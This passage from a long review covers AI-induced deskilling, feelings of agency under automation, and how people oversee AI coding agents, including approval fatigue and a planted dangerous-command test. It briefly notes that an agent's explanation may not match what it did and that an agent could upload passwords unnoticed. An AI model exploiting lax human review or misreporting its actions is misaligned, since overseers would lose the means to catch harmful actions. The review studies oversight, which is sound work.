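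The mix of patients may have changed, because Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything that decides who is on a waiting list. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which might have fallen as the clinics got busier. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which can happen by chance alone when ordinary months follow unusually good ones.

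Even if the doctors were missing more adenomas, they may not have lost the ability to find them. They were still doing almost half of their examinations without AI, so they had plenty of practice. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced would be unlikely to change much in three months for reasons unrelated to AI, but for the same reason they would be unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in that time. Budzyń and colleagues themselves favour the explanation that relying on AI makes doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when it is off. That would be a lapse in attention or effort, and it might disappear within days if the clinic removed the software for good.

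Other researchers have since found no decline. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 examined without it and followed the doctors' results over time. Detection without AI held steady after the software arrived, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. This was also an observational study, and in February 2026 the researchers agreed with critics that only large, long-term studies could settle the question. Budzyń and two co-authors described their own work as hypothesis-generating in a December 2025 reply to letters. A study that randomly assigned some clinics to get the software later than others, and tested all the doctors without it at intervals, would separate the effect of AI from a change in patients. Recording how long and how carefully the doctors searched would help show whether they had lost skill or were making less effort.

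### Learning with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied beginners instead. They recruited 52 software developers who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. Each developer had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

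The developers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and those without it averaged 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill someone checking an AI's work most needs. The developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could have been due to chance.

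These results show that people learned less with AI. They can't show that skills faded, because nobody had any skill with Trio to lose. Random assignment should have made the two groups similar to begin with, so it is much easier to attribute the difference to AI here than in the colonoscopy study.

The assistant probably reduced learning partly because people who used it ran into fewer errors. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors and had to solve them, while the typical developer with AI ran into one. Typing the code by hand was not enough alone, since people who typed out the AI's code scored about the same as people who pasted it. Shen and Tamkin analyzed screen recordings and identified six ways people used the assistant.

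| What developers did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began by asking questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
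| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The people who used AI to understand the code did about as well as those without it, or better. Using AI and learning seem compatible, since twelve people managed both. But the results don't establish that asking questions protects learning, because the developers chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers, and the highest average comes from only two people.

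The quiz also came minutes after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember a month later or whether the others would catch up with more experience. Most of these developers were still doing part of the work, so they weren't strictly supervising the AI. The four who had it write everything came closest. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an older chat model. Shen and Tamkin expect that AI agents, which require even less from the user, would reduce learning further, but they did not test any.

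It can be hard to measure what people can do without AI. In early trials of the experiment, about a third of the developers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. The researchers had to switch to a recruitment service that let them record participants' screens.

### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

Pilots and developers lose practice partly through their own choices, but their employers also decide how much practice to pay for. Li Gan, an economist, and Eric Gan, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built a mathematical model of that decision for an organisation where people and an automatic checker look for errors together, and the checker sometimes breaks down. They chose the model's numbers to illustrate their argument and did not take them from a real workplace.

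The model uses *d′*, the sensitivity measure from signal detection theory. Evidence from different sources adds up as *d′*² = 0.25 + *K* + *G*, where 0.25 represents what people can detect without special training, *K* their trained skill and *G* the checker. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of sound work, it detects a share Φ(*d′* − 1.645) of the errors, where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of the standard normal distribution below *x*.

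With a weak checker (*G* = 2.25), trained skill is very useful. Raising *K* from 0 to 1 increases detection from 47 to 59 per cent. With a strong checker (*G* = 16), the same improvement in skill increases detection only from 99.1 to 99.4 per cent. Practice costs the same in both cases, because people work more slowly than the machine, so an organisation with a strong checker has less reason to pay for it. After the checker has been working for a long time, the model organisations end up as follows:

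| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In the organisation with the strong checker, *K* has fallen to 0.48. While the checker works, *d′*² is 0.25 + 0.48 + 16 = 16.73, so *d′* is 4.09 and the organisation detects 99.3 per cent of errors. When the checker fails, *d′*² drops to 0.73 and *d′* to 0.85, and its people detect only 21.5 per cent. The organisation with the weak checker has a *K* of 5.12 and still detects 75.0 per cent without its checker. Most of the gap closes as people retrain, but some damage occurs before then.

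The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and pay for all the harm that undetected errors cause. They deliberately let skills go because it is cheaper on average, and over a long period the organisation with the strong checker misses fewer errors, 8.8 per cent against 15.0 per cent. This causes problems only if someone is relying on the staff to take over. Keeping enough skill to detect at least half of all errors during a breakdown would add about 15 per cent to the organisation's costs. Alternatively, tolerating false alarms on 20 per cent of sound work during the breakdown, instead of 5 per cent, would raise its initial detection rate from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent without extra training.

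The model assumes that everyone notices when the checker fails and that people make full use of its evidence when it works, though complacent supervisors may do neither. It also assumes that human skill and the checker can replace each other. If a tool produces results that only an expert can interpret, a better tool might make experts more valuable, and the conclusion would not follow. The model also treats an expert who retires like one who gets rusty, because both reduce the organisation's skill. This is reasonable when planning for a breakdown, but it does not help the employer choose between organising refresher courses and training beginners.

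Gan and Gan use a simpler calculation to show why promising to retrain people after a failure is not enough. Suppose an organisation needs a skill level of 1 to do its checking by hand, loses 10 per cent of its skill each period, and needs four periods before new training makes any difference. It must get through the period when the checker fails and the next three on the skill it already has. If it starts at exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729, so it falls short in three of the four periods. To still have a level of 1 in the fourth period, it must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.372.

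In general, if a share *q* of the skill survives each period and training takes *L* periods to take effect, the organisation needs 1/*q*^(*L*−1) times the required level at the start. It needs less if people are already in training. For example, if trainees who will add 0.2 will finish next period, a starting level of 1.15 is enough. It also needs less if doing the checks by hand keeps people in practice, which the calculation ignores. The 10 per cent loss is invented, and a real organisation would have to estimate its own by repeatedly testing people without the checker.

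### Does anyone still need the skill?

Losing a skill does not matter much if nobody will need it again. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may be reallocating their skill instead of losing it. These doctors can spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. The letter compares this shift to the adoption of calculators and autopilots, and concludes that the shift becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the machine is absent, impaired or misleading.

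This is a good objection to treating every lost skill as a harm, as readers of Braverman might. Shen and Tamkin partly accept it. They expect remembering the exact syntax of code to matter less as AI improves, and they left code writing out of their quiz. Gan and Gan note that an organisation may need little or no human skill in reserve if it can safely wait for repairs, suspend the work or use a second checker. The grower can leave her tomatoes on the plants for a day if the picking robots break down, but if the heating controls fail on a frosty night, someone has to know how to run the boiler.

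Whether to accept a loss of skill also depends on how much the machine adds. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. A gain of that size would have raised the Polish doctors' rate from 28.4 to 36.5 per cent. Even with their unaided rate down to 22.4 per cent, patients as a group would then have been better off as long as AI was available for more than about 43 per cent of examinations. But the doctors detected adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of their AI-assisted examinations, less than before AI arrived. On those figures, patients would be worse off even if AI were always available. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it. A change in patients would explain the low Polish figure just as well.

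More recent American evidence favours the AI. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports higher detection and nearly half the rate of interval cancers, which appear between one examination and the next. If AI prevents that many cancers, it would be worth some loss of unaided skill. However, HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* reports that the analysis compared patients from 2015–2019 with patients from 2022–2025. Although each group included more than 1.5 million people, other changes between those years could have contributed to the difference.

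The objection is weakest where people need the old skill to judge the machine's work or to learn something else. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, worry that trainees will learn to look for the software's markings instead of for growths, and so miss the kinds it detects poorly. Casner's pilots had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what it should do next. They may never have to navigate by radio beacon again, but a pilot who can't keep track of these things will also find it hard to notice when the computer is following the wrong route.

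## Do supervisors still feel that they are in control?

A supervisor who is alert, well informed and well practised may still feel that the machine produced the result while she looked on. Her sense of agency has then weakened, whether or not her actual control has. Until about 2012, psychologists studied this sense mostly through very simple acts, such as pressing a key and hearing a tone. Automation researchers have borrowed their theories and measures, and some of the problems that come with them.

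### Where the feeling comes from

One psychological account, the comparator model, ties the feeling to the control of movement. When the grower turns a vent crank, her brain sends a command to her arm and predicts what she will feel and see. She feels that she did it if the result matches the prediction, but the feeling weakens if the crank slips or the vent moves late.

Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) explain in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that the comparator model suits people's control of their own bodies better than their control of machines. In an experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, participants kept their arms at their sides while someone behind them reached forward through the sleeves of their smock. Participants felt some control over the other person's arms, especially when they heard each movement announced beforehand. They had sent no command to those arms,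 so they did not have the command-based prediction that the comparator model relies on.

The other main account is that people infer the feeling of control afterwards from whatever cues they have, such as whether the thing they wanted happened and whether anyone else could have done it. Success is a powerful cue. According to Wen and colleagues, people who reach their goal feel strongly in control even when the object did not move quite as they predicted.

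The two accounts can both be right if people combine the cues and give more weight to the more reliable ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person would rate their control at 3 out of 10 based on how well the result matched their prediction, and at 9 based on success. If success is four times as reliable a cue, the combined rating is (3 + 4 × 9)/5, or 7.8. If the mismatch becomes so obvious that it is four times as reliable as success, the rating drops to (4 × 3 + 9)/5, or 4.2. A feeling of control could therefore survive a good deal of outside help and then fall quickly.

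People's sense of agency also depends on what happens before they act. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes an experiment in which people felt more agency when they had more options, and least when they had only one.

### Ratings and shrinking intervals

The simplest way to measure how much control people feel they have is to ask them to rate it. However, Wen and colleagues warn that people who notice several experimental conditions tend to rate them differently, even if they feel equally in control in all of them. Answers may also differ depending on whether researchers ask people if they caused an event, if an object was under their control, or if they feel responsible.

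The main alternative is intentional binding, which Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported in 2002. When people press a key and a tone follows a quarter of a second later, they perceive the press as later and the tone as earlier than they were, so the gap seems shorter. The effect disappears when the movement is involuntary. In a simpler version, people estimate the length of the gap, and researchers take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. Participants can't easily adjust their answers to look good, but the estimates are noisy, so each person has to make many of them.

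It is doubtful whether binding measures agency at all. People may perceive any two events as closer together in time if they believe one caused the other, which NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) calls causal binding. Keisuke Suzuki, Warrick Roseboom and colleagues tested this in virtual reality for *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019). When they matched what people saw and when they saw it, binding was equally strong with and without an intentional action. The critique *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* adds that the early experiments had flaws, and that the later ones that do find an effect of intention find a rather small one.

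Binding and ratings also often don't match. In *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression*, people's binding had no detectable relation to their scores on a sense-of-agency questionnaire. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, stronger binding went with higher ratings in only one of six conditions, the one in which people moved actively and the result followed after a fifth of a second.

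### An autopilot and a joystick

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used both measures in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, with no experience of controlling an aircraft, watched a simulated aircraft follow its route. When another aircraft appeared in the way, the participant or the automation had to choose a new heading, dial it in and press a button to engage it. After a delay of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message announced whether the manoeuvre had worked.

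In the first condition, the participant chose the heading, dialled it in and pressed the button. In the second, the computer chose the heading. In the third, it also dialled the heading in, and in the fourth it also pressed the button while the participant watched. Participants took nine turns in each condition and estimated the delay each time. After the nine turns, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

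Participants estimated longer delays and gave lower ratings with each step that Berberian and colleagues automated. The first three conditions are the most informative because participants pressed the same button and waited for the same kind of message in all of them, and only their part in the earlier steps differed. Choosing and preparing an action therefore seems to contribute to the feeling of having caused its result, which a comparison of predicted and actual movement alone would not explain. The fourth condition is harder to interpret because participants pressed nothing, so they were timing the gap between two events on a screen.

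At the shortest delay, automation did not significantly change the estimates. People who have just been choosing and dialling may also judge time differently from people who have been waiting, for reasons unrelated to agency. Berberian and colleagues report that the two measures were strongly correlated (−0.84 on average). But they calculated this from four pairs of values per person, and any two things that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly over four points.

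Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) got a very different result in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*. In each of two experiments, 30 participants used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably across a screen. The computer secretly reduced their errors by a fixed percentage. With 90 per cent automation, a cursor that would have been 100 pixels off centre appeared only 10 pixels off. With full automation, it stayed on target whatever the participant did. After each trial of about 17 seconds, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had controlled the cursor and how well they had done.

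In Ueda and colleagues' first experiment, people felt more in control with 33 per cent automation than with none, and less in control with full automation. In the second, ratings at 80, 85 and 90 per cent were not detectably different from the manual level, so the boost from moderate automation was no longer detectable at 80 per cent. Ratings fell below the manual level at 95 per cent and were lower again under full automation. Ueda and colleagues put this turning point above 90 per cent.

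Participants rated their own performance higher as automation increased, all the way to full automation. But in the recordings that Ueda and colleagues publish, participants' joystick movements strayed further from the target with more automation. They had little chance to notice that they were steering worse, because the automation hid their errors and removed the information they needed to correct them.

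Several differences could explain why automation weakened the feeling of control in Berberian and colleagues' study, but did so only at very high levels of automation in Ueda and colleagues' study. Berberian and colleagues automated whole steps of the task, and participants could see this. Ueda and colleagues kept participants moving the joystick throughout (the cursor vanished if they stopped for more than a second) and did not tell them about the help. Secrecy is probably not the whole explanation, since Ueda and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which assistance raised felt control even when people knew about it. The questions also differed. Berberian and colleagues asked about causing a manoeuvre, while Ueda and colleagues asked about having a cursor under control.

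Driving with lane-keeping assistance resembles the joystick experiment. The grower's situation is closer to the autopilot experiment, because she sets a target and leaves the rest to the climate computer. The 90 per cent figure does not apply to her, because it is the share of tracking error that a computer removed, not a share of anyone's work. Ueda and colleagues expect the turning point to vary with the task. People steering a tanker that responds slowly to the helm, for instance, might feel in control at still higher levels of automation, because they can't predict the ship's movements well enough to notice a mismatch.

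### Control that people have not earned

Good results can make people feel in control of things they do not affect. In Nakashima and Kumada (2020), *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation*, 27 people pressed a key to brake a circle as it crossed a screen. They knew that the circle would sometimes stop by itself, which it did on three-quarters of the trials. When it stopped abruptly and there was no marked goal, people rated their sense of control much lower for the stops they had not caused. When it slowed gradually towards a marked goal, they rated the two kinds of stop almost alike, and the remaining difference just missed significance (*p* = 0.067).

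Two years later the same researchers made the circle flash white when people pressed the key, though the flash had nothing to do with stopping it. In Nakashima and Kumada (2022), *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, 24 people rated their control over automatic stops, in which they had no part, at an average of 5.82 out of 10 without the flash and 6.08 with it. A flash at a random moment lowered the rating. Even without a flash, people rated their control over automatic stops only about one point lower than their control over stops they really made, which averaged about 6.8.

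A greenhouse has both features that blurred the difference in the earlier experiment, because its temperature changes gradually and moves towards a target the grower can see. If a stop button lights up when she presses it, she may feel she has stopped the robot, although the light only shows that the button has power. Pagliari and colleagues note that such illusions are common in automated systems and might help keep operators engaged, but they recognise the ethical problem in producing them on purpose.

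### Giving instructions

Supervisors mostly act by giving a system instructions. Pagliari and colleagues cite research that found human commanders had a weaker sense of agency when they ordered someone to act than when they acted themselves.

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, replaced the subordinate with a computer. In the second of their two online experiments, 47 people pressed a key, the computer said "left" or "right", and a cartoon ghost moved that way, winning or losing points. Sometimes participants chose the direction with an arrow key, and sometimes they pressed the space bar and the computer picked at random.

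Participants judged that they had caused the ghost's movement when they had chosen the direction, and mostly denied it when they had not. But in both cases, they estimated that less time passed between the keypress and the computer's voice than between the voice and the movement. Didion and colleagues conclude that people immediately felt agency over the computer's response, but claimed agency over the outcome only on reflection.

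The first half of that conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The second gap ran from the computer's voice to the ghost's movement, so it neither began nor ended with the participant's own act. The researchers also adjusted the estimates, which made them average about zero overall. The scores can therefore show that one gap felt shorter than the other, but not that binding occurred in only one of them. The judgements are easier to interpret, and they suggest that a grower who asks for 17 °C will more readily consider the night temperature her doing than one who presses "optimise".

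Who takes the lead may also matter. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) compared three ways of replying to emails: without AI, by prompting an AI, and by answering questions that an AI asked before it wrote the reply. People felt the least agency and control when they answered questions. Judging by the published statistics, there were only 12 participants, but the difference was consistent among them. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (February 2026) argues that researchers should now measure whether people feel that a decision was theirs, because generative AI often influences people before they do anything that a keypress experiment could time.

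### Who feels responsible?

People can also feel less responsible when a machine only advises them. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), 31 cadets at the Belgian military academy played drone operators. On each trial they decided whether to attack an enemy, sometimes at the risk of killing allies nearby. In one block of trials they had only a basic display, in another they also had a scale showing the risk to allies, and in a third a system recommended whether to attack. The cadets made and confirmed every decision themselves.

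On a scale from −100 to 100, the cadets rated their responsibility at 84 with the basic display, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendations, though the last two ratings did not differ significantly. Binding did not change. A follow-up, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), gave cadets an aggressive or a cautious AI adviser. Both advisers swayed the cadets' decisions in the difficult cases, and the cadets felt less responsible with either one. Binding was weaker in moral dilemmas in the first experiment but stronger in the second, which is one more reason not to rely on it.

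It is worrying that the cadets felt less responsible even though they kept full authority. But if the advice changed some of their decisions, they may have been right to give it some of the credit. They also rated themselves only once per condition and knew that the conditions differed, which is the situation Wen and colleagues warn about.

A larger set of studies seems to point the other way. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked about 1,800 people in four studies to imagine a two-member team at a bank that made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The team was either two humans or a human and an AI. People assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, to the human whose teammate was an AI, even when they imagined being that human. In the first study, they gave themselves 48 points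 with an AI teammate and 41 with a human one. The second study suggested that this is because people think an AI has less freedom to act otherwise.

These results are compatible with the cadets' because the studies make different comparisons. The cadets felt less responsible with a machine's help than without it. The bank studies compare a machine with a human colleague, and sharing a decision with a colleague may make people feel even less responsible. Accepting blame for an imaginary loan is also easier than accepting it for a real one.

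Another scenario study, *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026), varied how much of a legal decision the AI handled. As the AI's role grew from small to large, ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 out of 7, and ratings of control fell from 5.07 to 3.32. But the scenarios described how much authority the human had, so participants may partly have been repeating what they had read.

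Some people may use a machine because they want to feel less responsible. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people dividing money with someone else could use an AI. Those who did gave the other person less, and people were more likely to use the AI if they attributed more responsibility to it. Because people chose whether to use the AI, the experiment can't show that using it changed how they felt.

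### Does the feeling affect the work?

Pagliari and colleagues give several reasons to expect that a weak sense of agency worsens supervision. People pay more attention to events that they control and remember them better, and brain signals linked to noticing errors are weaker when people feel less agency. These findings are only indirect evidence that a grower who feels less agency is more likely to overlook a jammed vent. Both Pagliari and colleagues and Wen and colleagues also cite the test-track experiment in which attentive drivers still hit an object. Those drivers may have felt no agency, but their trust in the car explains the crashes just as well.

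The nearest thing to evidence from professionals comes from the licensed nuclear crews described earlier. They felt further out of the loop as the software did more, but their handling of the stuck valve did not get detectably worse. The crews were in a simulator, and feeling out of the loop is not quite the same as having a low sense of agency. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the feeling as a measure of performance.

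Berberian and colleagues planned to test whether systems that produce a stronger sense of agency also produce better performance. None of the experiments in this section settles that question for supervisors. Each lasted a single session, and nearly all the participants were students, volunteers or people recruited online. None followed working supervisors for months, measuring how much control they felt and how many failures they caught. Such a study would be awkward to run because asking for a rating or a time estimate interrupts the work. Brain recordings would avoid this interruption. Wen and colleagues describe a brain rhythm that weakens when people feel in control of a continuous movement, but many other mental states can affect the same signal.

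Wrongly feeling in control can be more dangerous than wrongly feeling powerless, because a supervisor who feels in control has no reason to investigate. For example, if a greenhouse's climate computer doesn't use the grower's temperature targets, she will still feel in control as long as the results are good. She can find the fault only by setting a temperature the software would not have chosen and checking whether the greenhouse reaches it.

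## What happens when people supervise AI agents?

The grower can test her climate computer by setting an unusual temperature and reading a thermometer. An AI agent is harder to check because it can do a job in many good and bad ways, and nobody can list them all in advance. If she tells one to sort out this week's late orders, it might read her email, write a short program to match customers with deliveries, correct a spreadsheet and send apologies to forty restaurants.

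To judge the agent's work, she has to read it. A jammed vent eventually shows up as a dip in a graph, but an apology sent to the wrong restaurant looks the same as one sent to the right restaurant. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that agents produce commands, files and explanations faster than people can review them, and that an agent's explanation may not match what it did. The paper also notes that the user and the overseer are now often the same person. A nuclear operator is licensed, and their job is to watch the plant. Someone using an agent wants the task finished, but is also expected to delay it by checking the agent's work.

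The overseer of an AI agent has an easier time than a driver in one way, because many agents wait for approval before doing something that could cause harm (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale). The agent won't go ahead until she answers, so she can take as long as she likes to read the request.

### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

Most of the evidence on agents comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and reports that users accepted 93 per cent of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent.

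A high approval rate doesn't prove that anyone is careless. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9 per cent of requests. Anthropic contrasts the 97 per cent with how users respond to Claude Code's plans for whole pieces of work, which they reject 39 per cent of the time. People probably do read plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A user may reject one because she prefers another approach, while most single commands are routine.

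To test whether people notice harmful requests, researchers have to know which requests are harmful. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on a project set up for the test. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused.

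Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 per cent of the time. Those who saw it after 50 or more other requests refused it about 5 per cent of the time. This looks like approval fatigue. It resembles the vigilance decrement, except that the testers had to answer requests that interrupted them rather than spot a faint signal on a screen.

Fatigue explains only a small part of the result. If every tester had done as well as the early ones, about 179 would have refused the command instead of 143, so the decline during the session accounts for roughly 36 of the 910 approvals. Testers may also have brought a habit of approving requests from earlier work with agents or other software, which could explain more of the approvals. The comparison also involves different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who got through 50 requests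 may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

A rough calculation using signal detection theory suggests that the testers may have been bad at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, as well as reluctant to refuse. If they refused 3 per cent of harmless commands, which is how often Claude Code users refuse requests in general, then catching 13.6 per cent of the dangerous ones corresponds to a low sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.8 and a criterion (*c*) of about 1.5, which indicates strong reluctance to refuse. Without that reluctance (*c* = 0), they would catch about 65 per cent of the dangerous commands but also refuse 35 per cent of the harmless ones.

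The totals would be almost the same if one tester in nine read and understood every request while the rest hardly looked. In that case, most of the testers might have recognised the danger if they had read the command. Because each person saw only one dangerous command, the study can't distinguish people who didn't read it from people who read it but didn't understand it.

The study also can't show how people behave when the files are their own. A tester who approves the deletion of a practice database loses nothing, so she has less reason to read the request than a programmer whose customers depend on the real one. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why an automatic checker would replace most of these requests by default. (A later section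 compares the checker with people.) The 13.6 per cent figure suggests that careless approval is common, but it shouldn't be treated as an estimate of how often programmers at work would miss the same command.

### What is a permission request worth?

As in the greenhouse, a check is worthwhile only if the average loss it prevents exceeds its cost. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and each interruption costs 10p of the user's time. If people catch 90 per cent of harmful requests, the interruptions are worthwhile when the average loss from a harmful request is above about £1,100. That threshold rises to about £7,400 if they catch 13.6 per cent, as the testers did, and to £20,000 at 5 per cent, the rate late in a session. Adding requests can therefore lower the value of each one if people become less attentive as the number grows.

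The person who clicks "approve" may also not bear the loss if something goes wrong. Approving without checking saves her ten seconds, but a leaked customer list harms her employer and the customers. Approving by habit can therefore make sense for her and still be bad for them.

Many users no longer receive some of the approval requests. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows nearly anything, because the agent can write a program to do it. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off entirely. The 97 per cent approval rate excludes actions that these settings let through.

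### Do experienced users watch instead?

A user who switches off the requests may still be supervising in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how use of Claude Code changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions did so in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced ones in about 9 per cent. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

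Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action.

This view has some support. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, and a user can hardly interrupt one that short without looking at the screen. People who had stopped caring would presumably interrupt less often, not more.

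The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises the same figures less favourably, as showing that experienced users grant agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Even at 9 per cent, they don't interrupt in about ten turns out of eleven. Part of the increase in interruptions may also come from the change in settings. A user can refuse a command when the agent asks first, but has to interrupt to stop it once the agent no longer asks, so interruptions would rise even if she objected to exactly the same commands as before.

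Counting interruptions per turn could also hide a decline in supervision. Suppose a beginner's turns average 4 actions and an experienced user's average 12. A beginner who interrupts 5 times in 100 turns then does so once every 80 actions, while an experienced user who interrupts 9 times does so once every 133. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action. The most experienced users are also unusual. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day.

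Few of the reasons users interrupted agents had much to do with danger. The most common, at 32 per cent of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent when the user already had enough help to continue alone. These interruptions suggest that users were engaged with the task, but they don't show that users would notice a command that quietly deleted the wrong files. Anthropic did not measure what share of harmful actions its users stopped.

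People need to correct a better agent less often, so a fall in interventions does not prove neglect. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Agents can take over some of the work of noticing problems by stopping to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. The user's role is then similar to that of Waymo's remote staff, who wait for a request. Stopping to ask helps when the agent detects that something is unclear, but not when it confidently makes a mistake.

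### Reading the plan instead of the code

Interviews give a better idea of what users look at. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers put a lot of work into supervision before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, drew up a plan with the agent and divided the job into small pieces. Once the agent was running, they rarely watched it. Most never deliberately read its reasoning, and those who did mostly skimmed it.

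Afterwards, several of the developers took the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, and if it looked right, they assumed the work was right. This saves a lot of reading, and it helps explain the high rejection rate for plans, since these developers did much of their checking at that stage. But a plan shows only what the agent was supposed to do. The grower could approve a good plan to apologise to the restaurants with late orders, and the agent could still use last week's list by mistake.

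Many also relied on tests, which are small programs that check whether the code gives the right results. One developer argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code. That could work for a calculation with a known answer, but tests only check what somebody thought to test, and some of the developers had the agent write the tests too. An ordering website might pass every test of its billing and still let one customer read another's address.

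The developers trusted the agent most on the subjects they knew least about. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language new to them a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code looked legitimate. Another gave the same instructions to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the agents are right, but two agents trained on similar material may make the same mistake.

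Not everyone took these shortcuts. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. Others checked prototypes less strictly than code that had to fit into an existing system, which is a sensible way to weigh the effort of checking against the harm from missed errors. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to a job too big to do exhaustively.

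Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers' tasks were also small, which made watching less necessary, and agents in 2026 run for longer. The interviews show that some experienced people have these habits, but not how common the habits are or how many errors these people miss.

### Careful about code, less careful about actions

Tests and code review also miss actions by an agent that leave no trace in the code. An agent can write a flawless program and upload a file of passwords while writing it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 to see whether people who check an agent's code also check its actions.

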